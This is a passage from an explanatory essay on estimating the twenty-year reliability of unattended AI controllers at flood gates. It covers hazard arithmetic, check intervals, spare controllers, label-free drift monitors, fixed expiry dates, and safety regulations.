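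Gradual deterioration is easier to detect if testers measure it directly. A pass-or-fail test needs about 50 units to show, at 60% confidence, that fewer than 2% are defective. If testers instead measure a quantity that follows a bell curve, and typical units are far from the limit, five units may be enough for 90% confidence. For the leak detector, measuring the pressure sensor's error would reveal the drift years before the first missed leak. Such measurements don't detect sudden failures, so the Sandia paper advises sampling for both gradual deterioration and sudden failures.

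An owner of 500 monitoring stations could do the same by recalling 25 of them each year. The owner has to choose them at random, because stations near a road may wear less than those on a mountain. Each recalled station arrives with the wear and memory it has accumulated in use. Testers can give it current inputs with known answers and let present-day attackers try to break in. Units kept in a warehouse cost less to retrieve, but they haven't been exposed to the weather or done the stations' work.

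This is the only method that tests old hardware, old memory and new inputs together. It gives an upper limit on the share of stations that have failed by the test date, but not on the share that will fail later. If the sample shows a serious problem, the owner can stop trusting the stations still in the field or replace them, but cannot repair them and still leave them unattended.

### Methods against causes of failure

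In the table, "20 years" means a method can give an upper limit on the failure rate for the whole service life if its assumptions hold. "So far" means a limit only for the ages or dates that tested units have reached. A dash means the method gives neither a limit nor a useful forecast.

| Method | Worn hardware and sensors | Rare errors on familiar inputs | Dates and counters | Changing world | Growing memory | Better attackers |
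|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backtest | – | – | – | Forecast | – | Forecast |
| Heating the hardware | 20 years | – | – | – | – | – |
| Running more tasks | – | 20 years | – | – | Forecast | – |
| Corrupting the inputs | Forecast, for sensors | – | – | – | – | – |
| Setting the clock forward | – | – | 20 years | – | – | – |
| Injecting faults | 20 years, if the fault rate is known | – | – | – | – | – |
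| Gumbel-tail method | – | Forecast | – | – | – | – |
| Staged deployment | So far | 20 years, if faults are unlikely | – | So far | So far | So far |
| Recalling sample units | So far | So far | So far | So far | So far | So far |

No method gives a 20-year limit for a changing world, a growing memory or better attackers. The limits in the other columns rely on something builders can reproduce in advance, such as a chemical reaction, a familiar image or a date. Builders could fill part of the memory column by resetting the agent every 90 days, but they can't reset the world or the attackers.

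## What would a twenty-year estimate look like, and how much would checks change it?

No single method covers every cause of failure, so an owner who wants one 20-year estimate has to combine measured rates with assumed ones. The example below and all its numbers are invented.

A town installs 100 identical controllers at flood gates along a river and plans to leave them alone for 20 years. Each controller has a camera and a frozen model that reads the water level from the image. When the water gets too high, the controller closes the gate. A controller has failed if it can no longer do this reliably.

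The builders first run all 100 controllers for two years, and none fails. With 200 unit-years of exposure and no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/200, or 1.5% a year, at 95% confidence. If the rate stays constant at that bound, a controller's cumulative hazard over 20 years is 0.30, which gives it a 74% chance of surviving.

### Adding wear and attacks

The town then considers two causes that the test could hardly have shown. Cameras and circuit boards wear out, with a cumulative hazard of (t/25)³ at age t. There is also a 2% chance each year of an attack that disables every controller at once. After 20 years, the three cumulative hazards add up to

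0.30 + 0.51 + 0.40 = 1.21

and the chance of surviving falls to exp(−1.21), or about 30%.

| Age (years) | Test bound only | With wear-out | With wear-out and attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% | 97% | 93% |
| 5 | 93% | 92% | 83% |
| 10 | 86% | 81% | 66% |
| 12 | 84% | 75% | 59% |
| 15 | 80% | 64% | 48% |
| 20 | 74% | 44% | 30% |

In the two-year test, the builders should expect 100 × (2/25)³ = 0.05 wear-out failures and have a 96% chance of seeing no attack. The chance that they see neither a wear-out failure nor an attack is 91%. By year 20, wear-out alone disables working controllers at a rate of 7.7% a year, about five times the bound from the test.

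The 2% rate for attacks is also a guess about the next 20 years. If the rate starts at 2% and grows by 10% a year as attackers improve, survival falls to 13%, but the chance of an attack-free test is still 96%.

### Adding drift

The riverbank also changes as algae cover the wall, trees grow, and the town rebuilds a bridge in the background. Say the model starts at 95% accuracy, the town's limit is 90%, and accuracy falls by 0.42 percentage points a year. Accuracy then drops below the limit near the end of year 12. All the controllers run the same model, so the 59% that are still working fail together, and survival at year 20 is zero.

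If accuracy fell by 0.24 points a year instead, the model would stay above the limit for the full 20 years. Over a two-year test, the losses at these two rates would differ by less than 0.4 points. Measuring the loss with a standard error of 0.1 points would take roughly 100,000 labelled images at the start and as many at the end. Even then, the builders would have to assume that accuracy keeps falling at the same rate.

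An owner who thinks the drift has a 50% chance of crossing the limit within 20 years can halve the survival probability, from 30% to 15%. This 15% is the average of a future where the drift stays within the limit and the survival probability remains 30%, and one where it crosses the limit and every controller fails.

### When hazards can be added

Adding cumulative hazards is the same as multiplying survival probabilities. A controller is still working at year 20 only if no cause of failure has stopped it, so its chance of surviving that long is 0.74 × 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.30. This holds only if any one cause is enough to stop the controller and the causes act independently.

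Adding the failure probabilities themselves is a common shortcut. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, allow it for independent parts that each have a small chance of failing. The three probabilities here, 26%, 40% and 33%, are too large for the shortcut. They add up to 99%, but the true chance of failure is 70%.

The causes of failure can be dependent in two ways, which have opposite effects on the estimate. One is that some sites may be harsher than others. If half the controllers have one and a half times the average hazard from both wear and random faults, and the rest have half the average, then survival without attacks is 48%. Multiplying the fleet's average survival probabilities for the two causes, as if they were independent, gives 46%, which is slightly too pessimistic.

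One cause of failure can also make another worse. A slightly dirty lens and a slightly outdated model might each be harmless alone, but together they could push accuracy below the limit. Adding up rates measured separately would then underestimate the total failure rate. Finding such combinations requires testing old hardware with new inputs.

For an attack on the whole design, the 100 controllers count as one, so the test provides only two years of evidence and the zero-failure bound is 3/2, or 1.5 attacks a year. A test without failures therefore barely supports the assumed 2%.

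### What a common cause does to a fleet

A common cause of failure doesn't change the average number of survivors, but it changes which outcomes are likely. If attacks struck each controller separately, about 30 of the 100 would still work at year 20, and the number would almost certainly be between 20 and 40. If a single attack disables all of them, there is a 33% chance that none survives and a 67% chance that about 44 do.

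Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, distinguish sudden shocks from shared stresses, such as heat or humidity, that make units fail over time. An attack is a shock, while damp that gets into every enclosure is a shared stress. An owner who finds the first corroded board may still have time to save the others. Drift in a frozen model also builds up gradually, but the controllers may cross the accuracy limit at almost the same time.

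### Reporting a range

A single figure of 30% would hide how little of it comes from data. A more useful report changes one assumption at a time and shows the effect on 20-year survival:

| Assumption | Milder value | Survival | Harsher value | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random failures | None | 40% | 1.5% a year | 30% |
| Scale of the wear-out curve | 40 years | 44% | 20 years | 18% |
| Attacks on all controllers | 0.5% a year | 40% | 5% a year | 16% |
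| Drift crosses the limit | After year 20 | 30% | In year 12 | 0% |

Only the first row is based on the two-year test. If the test were doubled to 400 unit-years with no failures, the bound on random failures would halve and the estimate would rise from 30% to 35%. Ageing the circuit boards in an oven, or comparing old and new pictures of the river, could change the estimate more.

Before counting drift, the estimated chance of survival over 20 years is 80% with all the mild values and 10% with all the harsh ones. Over five years, the same assumptions give 97% and 71%. Nobody has measured how likely the extreme values are, so these ranges are not confidence intervals. The town can still use them to choose a service life, since a five-year plan depends much less on guesses than a 20-year one.

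Field data would narrow the ranges, but clustered failures provide less information than the same number of independent ones. For example, Waymo's monthly counts of disengagements in California had about twice the variance expected of independent events. Pan and colleagues therefore increased the standard error of the monthly trend from 0.011 to 0.016. The estimated decline of 2% a month, which had looked like weak evidence of improvement, was then indistinguishable from no change.

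### How long does a failure stay hidden?

A failed controller matters only when the river rises. Until then, nobody knows that it has failed unless somebody checks. If hidden failures occur at a constant rate λ and a technician checks every τ years and repairs whatever has failed, the average share of time a controller is out of action is

1 − (1 − exp(−λτ)) / (λτ) ≈ λτ/2

The approximation on the right holds because the chance of a failure between two checks is about λτ, and on average the failure happens halfway through the interval. Lundteigen and Rausand call the result the average probability of failure on demand. For the town, it is the chance that the controller is out of action when a flood arrives at a random time.

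At 1.5% a year, the interval between checks has a large effect:

| Time between checks | Average share of time out of action |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.06% |
| 1 year | 0.75% |
| 5 years | 3.7% |
| 10 years | 7.1% |
| 20 years (no checks during service) | 14% |

A controller is out of action for an average of 2.7 days a year if it is checked yearly, and for an average of 2.7 years out of the 20, mostly towards the end, if it is never checked. A single visit in year ten halves the downtime of a controller that would otherwise go unchecked. A controller that a technician visits every year is no longer unattended, so the difference between these figures is also the reliability the town gives up by not sending one.

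When wear-out and attacks are included, a system is out of action for an average of about 35% of the time without checks and 3% with yearly checks. These figures assume that the technician also closes the security flaw after an attack, and they leave out drift.

If a repair takes a month and leaves the gate unprotected, that downtime also adds λ/12, or about 0.13 percentage points.

A check that misses some failures helps much less. *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023), the 61508 Association's guide to these calculations, puts the failures a check misses in a separate "residual" category. Suppose the technician tests the motor, the power supply and the camera, but not whether the model can recognise high water, and so misses a fifth of all failures. Those failures build up for 20 years, and the controller is out of action about 3.5% of the time, nearly five times as much as with complete checks.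 A good check would show the camera a realistic picture of a flood and confirm that the gate closes.

### Spare controllers

The town could install two controllers at each gate, either of which can close it. If they fail independently and a technician checks both at the same time, Lundteigen and Rausand give the share of time when neither works as about (λτ)²/3. With yearly checks, that is 0.0075%, a hundredth of the share for one controller.

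But some failures will hit both controllers. If β is the share of failures with a common cause, the formula becomes

((1 − β)λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2

The second term represents the common cause as one extra component that can disable both controllers. With β at 10%, both controllers are unavailable at once 0.08% of the time, and the common cause accounts for more than 90% of that time.

| Controllers at each gate | Out of action with yearly checks | Out of action with no checks in 20 years |
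|---|---|---|
| One | 0.75% | 14% |
| Two, failing independently | 0.0075% | 2.4% |
| Two, 10% common causes | 0.08% | 3.4% |
| Three, 10% common causes | 0.075% | 1.8% |

One controller with yearly checks is therefore better than three that nobody checks. A third controller adds almost nothing if the town checks every year, because it does not protect against the common cause.

A β of 10% may be far too low for an AI system. Two copies of the same frozen model, watching the same river through similar cameras, will misread the same unfamiliar scene. For that kind of error β is close to 100%, and the second copy gives almost no protection. A float that rises with the water and closes the gate mechanically would be a much better spare, because glare, drift and hackers don't affect it.

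The timing of checks also matters. If the technician checks the two controllers six months apart, and checks the other as well whenever one turns out to have failed, a common-cause shock stays hidden for three months on average instead of six. That roughly halves the time when both are out of action, though it takes two trips a year.

Careless repairs can cancel much of this benefit. If the technician disconnects both controllers for a month whenever one needs repair, the gate is unprotected 0.25% of the time because of repairs, about three times as much as because of hidden failures. Lundteigen and Rausand find the same problem in their example and advise against disconnecting both controllers when repairs are slow.

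### Can the system check itself?

Automatic monitoring could replace some visits. A controller can easily detect a dead camera or a full disk, but checking whether its model still gives right answers is much harder, because nobody is there to measure the actual water level.

Several methods rely on indirect signs. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, compare the model's answers with those of many slightly altered versions of its last layer. On familiar data, they record the largest disagreement between the model and any of these versions. If later disagreement exceeds nearly all the recorded values, the monitor raises an alarm. The monitor needs little computing power and no training data, so it could run on the controller itself.

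Such a monitor still can't detect pure concept drift, in which only the right answers change. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that its method can detect a change in the right answers only if the inputs change too. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) confirmed this limit in two areas of use, where every indirect measure showed exactly zero change.

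At the flood gates, this could happen if the town built houses on low ground near the river. A water level that used to be harmless would now be dangerous, even though pictures of the river would look the same as before.

A monitor can miss a drop in accuracy of almost any size. In *When to Trust a PFN*, Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor for models that classify rows of data in tables. The monitor briefly retrains the end of the model to contradict its own answers on a new batch while staying right on a few known cases. If this is unusually easy, the new batch probably differs from the familiar data. When the researchers swapped the right answers without changing the inputs, accuracy fell by 52 to 98 percentage points. On nine of ten datasets, the monitor was hardly more likely to raise an alarm than with no change at all. It was more likely to raise one on the tenth,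 where the way the researchers drew the samples had slightly changed the inputs.

Changing only how common each answer was barely affected accuracy, but the monitor detected the change strongly on seven of the ten datasets. The monitor can therefore miss a disaster and raise an alarm over something harmless. On two datasets with natural but harmless changes, it raised an alarm every time. Requiring the model's confidence to drop as well before an alarm increased the average share of harmless cases that raised no alarm from 50% to 83%, but reduced detection of harmful changes from 80% to 77%. This extra condition is risky for an overconfident model, because its confidence may not drop when its answers get worse.

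### False alarms over 20 years

Even a small false-alarm rate adds up. If a monitor runs once a month and has a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one in 20 years is

1 − 0.99^240 = 91%

If an alarm shuts the controller down until somebody visits, the monitor will probably disable a healthy controller. Nguyen and colleagues measured false-alarm rates of 6% to 7% per check in stress tests of their monitor. At those rates, monthly checks would shut down half of all healthy controllers within about a year.

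To keep the 20-year risk at 1%, the monthly rate must be about one in 24,000. The researchers guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most α + 1/(K + 1), where α is the rate the builders choose and K is the number of calibration rounds on familiar data. Guaranteeing one in 24,000 would take at least 24,000 rounds, compared with 50 in their main experiments. The guarantee also assumes that familiar conditions continue, so it wouldn't cover false alarms caused by a harmless change in the scenery.

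Requiring alarms in two successive months would reduce the 20-year risk from 91% to about 2% if false alarms are independent. But a long drought could easily cause false alarms two months in a row. The monitor would also take a month longer to react to a real problem.

The response to an alarm matters as much as how often alarms occur. Pan and colleagues recommend responses that become stronger as the danger increases, from extra logging to isolating the system. The flood-gate controller could hand control to the mechanical float instead of shutting down. A false alarm would then make the gate less precise, but wouldn't leave the town unprotected.

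Correct labels from another source would remove much of the difficulty. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests making substitute labels from simple rules or other models when real ones are scarce. The float could provide such labels every day, as long as it doesn't jam. Or the controllers could send home 300 random pictures a year for a person to label. With 300 labels, the standard error near the 90% limit is 1.7 points, which is small enough to reveal a fall from 95% to 90% if somebody checks the results.

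### Switching off on a fixed date

If nobody can detect every failure, builders can at least limit how long a system runs. Land mines offer a rare case of an international rule with numbers for this. *Protocol II as amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a treaty on mines and booby traps, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance:

- At most 10% may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
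- At most one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

The second limit relies on a back-up called self-deactivation, in which an essential part, such as a battery, runs out permanently. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the limit allows the back-up to fail in at most 1% of the mines that didn't self-destruct. A battery makes a good back-up because it runs out even if the electronics are broken.

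Mines failed to self-destruct much more often in the field than their makers' figures implied. According to GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), the US Department of Defense put the self-destruct failure rate at one in 10,000. Proving-ground tests of almost 67,000 mines had left none live, which supports a rate of live mines below about one in 22,000. US forces used about 118,000 such mines in the 1991 Gulf War, so at the Department's rate about 12 should have failed to self-destruct. A contractor clearing one of seven sectors in Kuwait reported finding 1,977, or 1.7% of all those used.

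The Department of Defense objected that GAO's draft contained factual inaccuracies and questioned whether the contractor had identified the mines correctly. The contractor reported 746 duds of one type, although the military had recorded firing only 432. But GAO noted that the department offered no alternative count, and an Army study in 2000 found dud rates above 7% for one version of that type and above 10% for another. A mine that fails to self-destruct may still be disabled by a dead battery, so the count in Kuwait doesn't show how many could still work.

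A ten-year expiry on the flood-gate controllers would come before the drift crosses the limit. Without an expiry, about 59 controllers would still be running at the end of year 12 and would go on misreading the river. An expiry would apply to the 66 still working at year ten. If it failed in one in 1,000 controllers, the most the treaty allows, the expected number left running would be 0.07. At the failure rate reported from Kuwait, the expected number would be about one.

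Expiry also stops controllers that still work, so it makes sense only if the float or another safe fallback takes over. The software clock might jump to a wrong date, so the builders should add a second limit, such as a sealed battery that the controller can't recharge.

### Rules on monitoring after deployment

IEC 61508, the standard for electronic safety systems, treats checks as part of the design. It leaves engineers to choose a checking interval that meets the target, and requires the operator to carry out the checks, keep records, and compare actual failure rates with the assumed ones. For a safety function needed less than once a year, safety integrity level 2 allows an average probability of failure on demand between 0.1% and 1%, and level 1 allows between 1% and 10%. By this arithmetic alone, one flood-gate controller falls within level 2 if it is checked yearly, but its 14% without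 checks is too high even for level 1. The standard also has design and software requirements that would be hard to meet with a frozen neural network.

The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life. People must also be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. Providers must report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The Act doesn't set a maximum failure rate or a fixed interval between checks. Its list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but doesn't name flood defences.

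The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires makers of medical devices to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, normally within 30 days. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency also recommended that makers of AI devices plan how to monitor performance after release, but FDA guidance isn't binding. Makers can ask the FDA to approve certain future updates in advance, but this helps only if somebody can install the updates.

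EU and US reporting deadlines start when a company learns that something has gone wrong. If a controller silently misreads the river and nobody checks it, the company may not learn of the error until the town floods.
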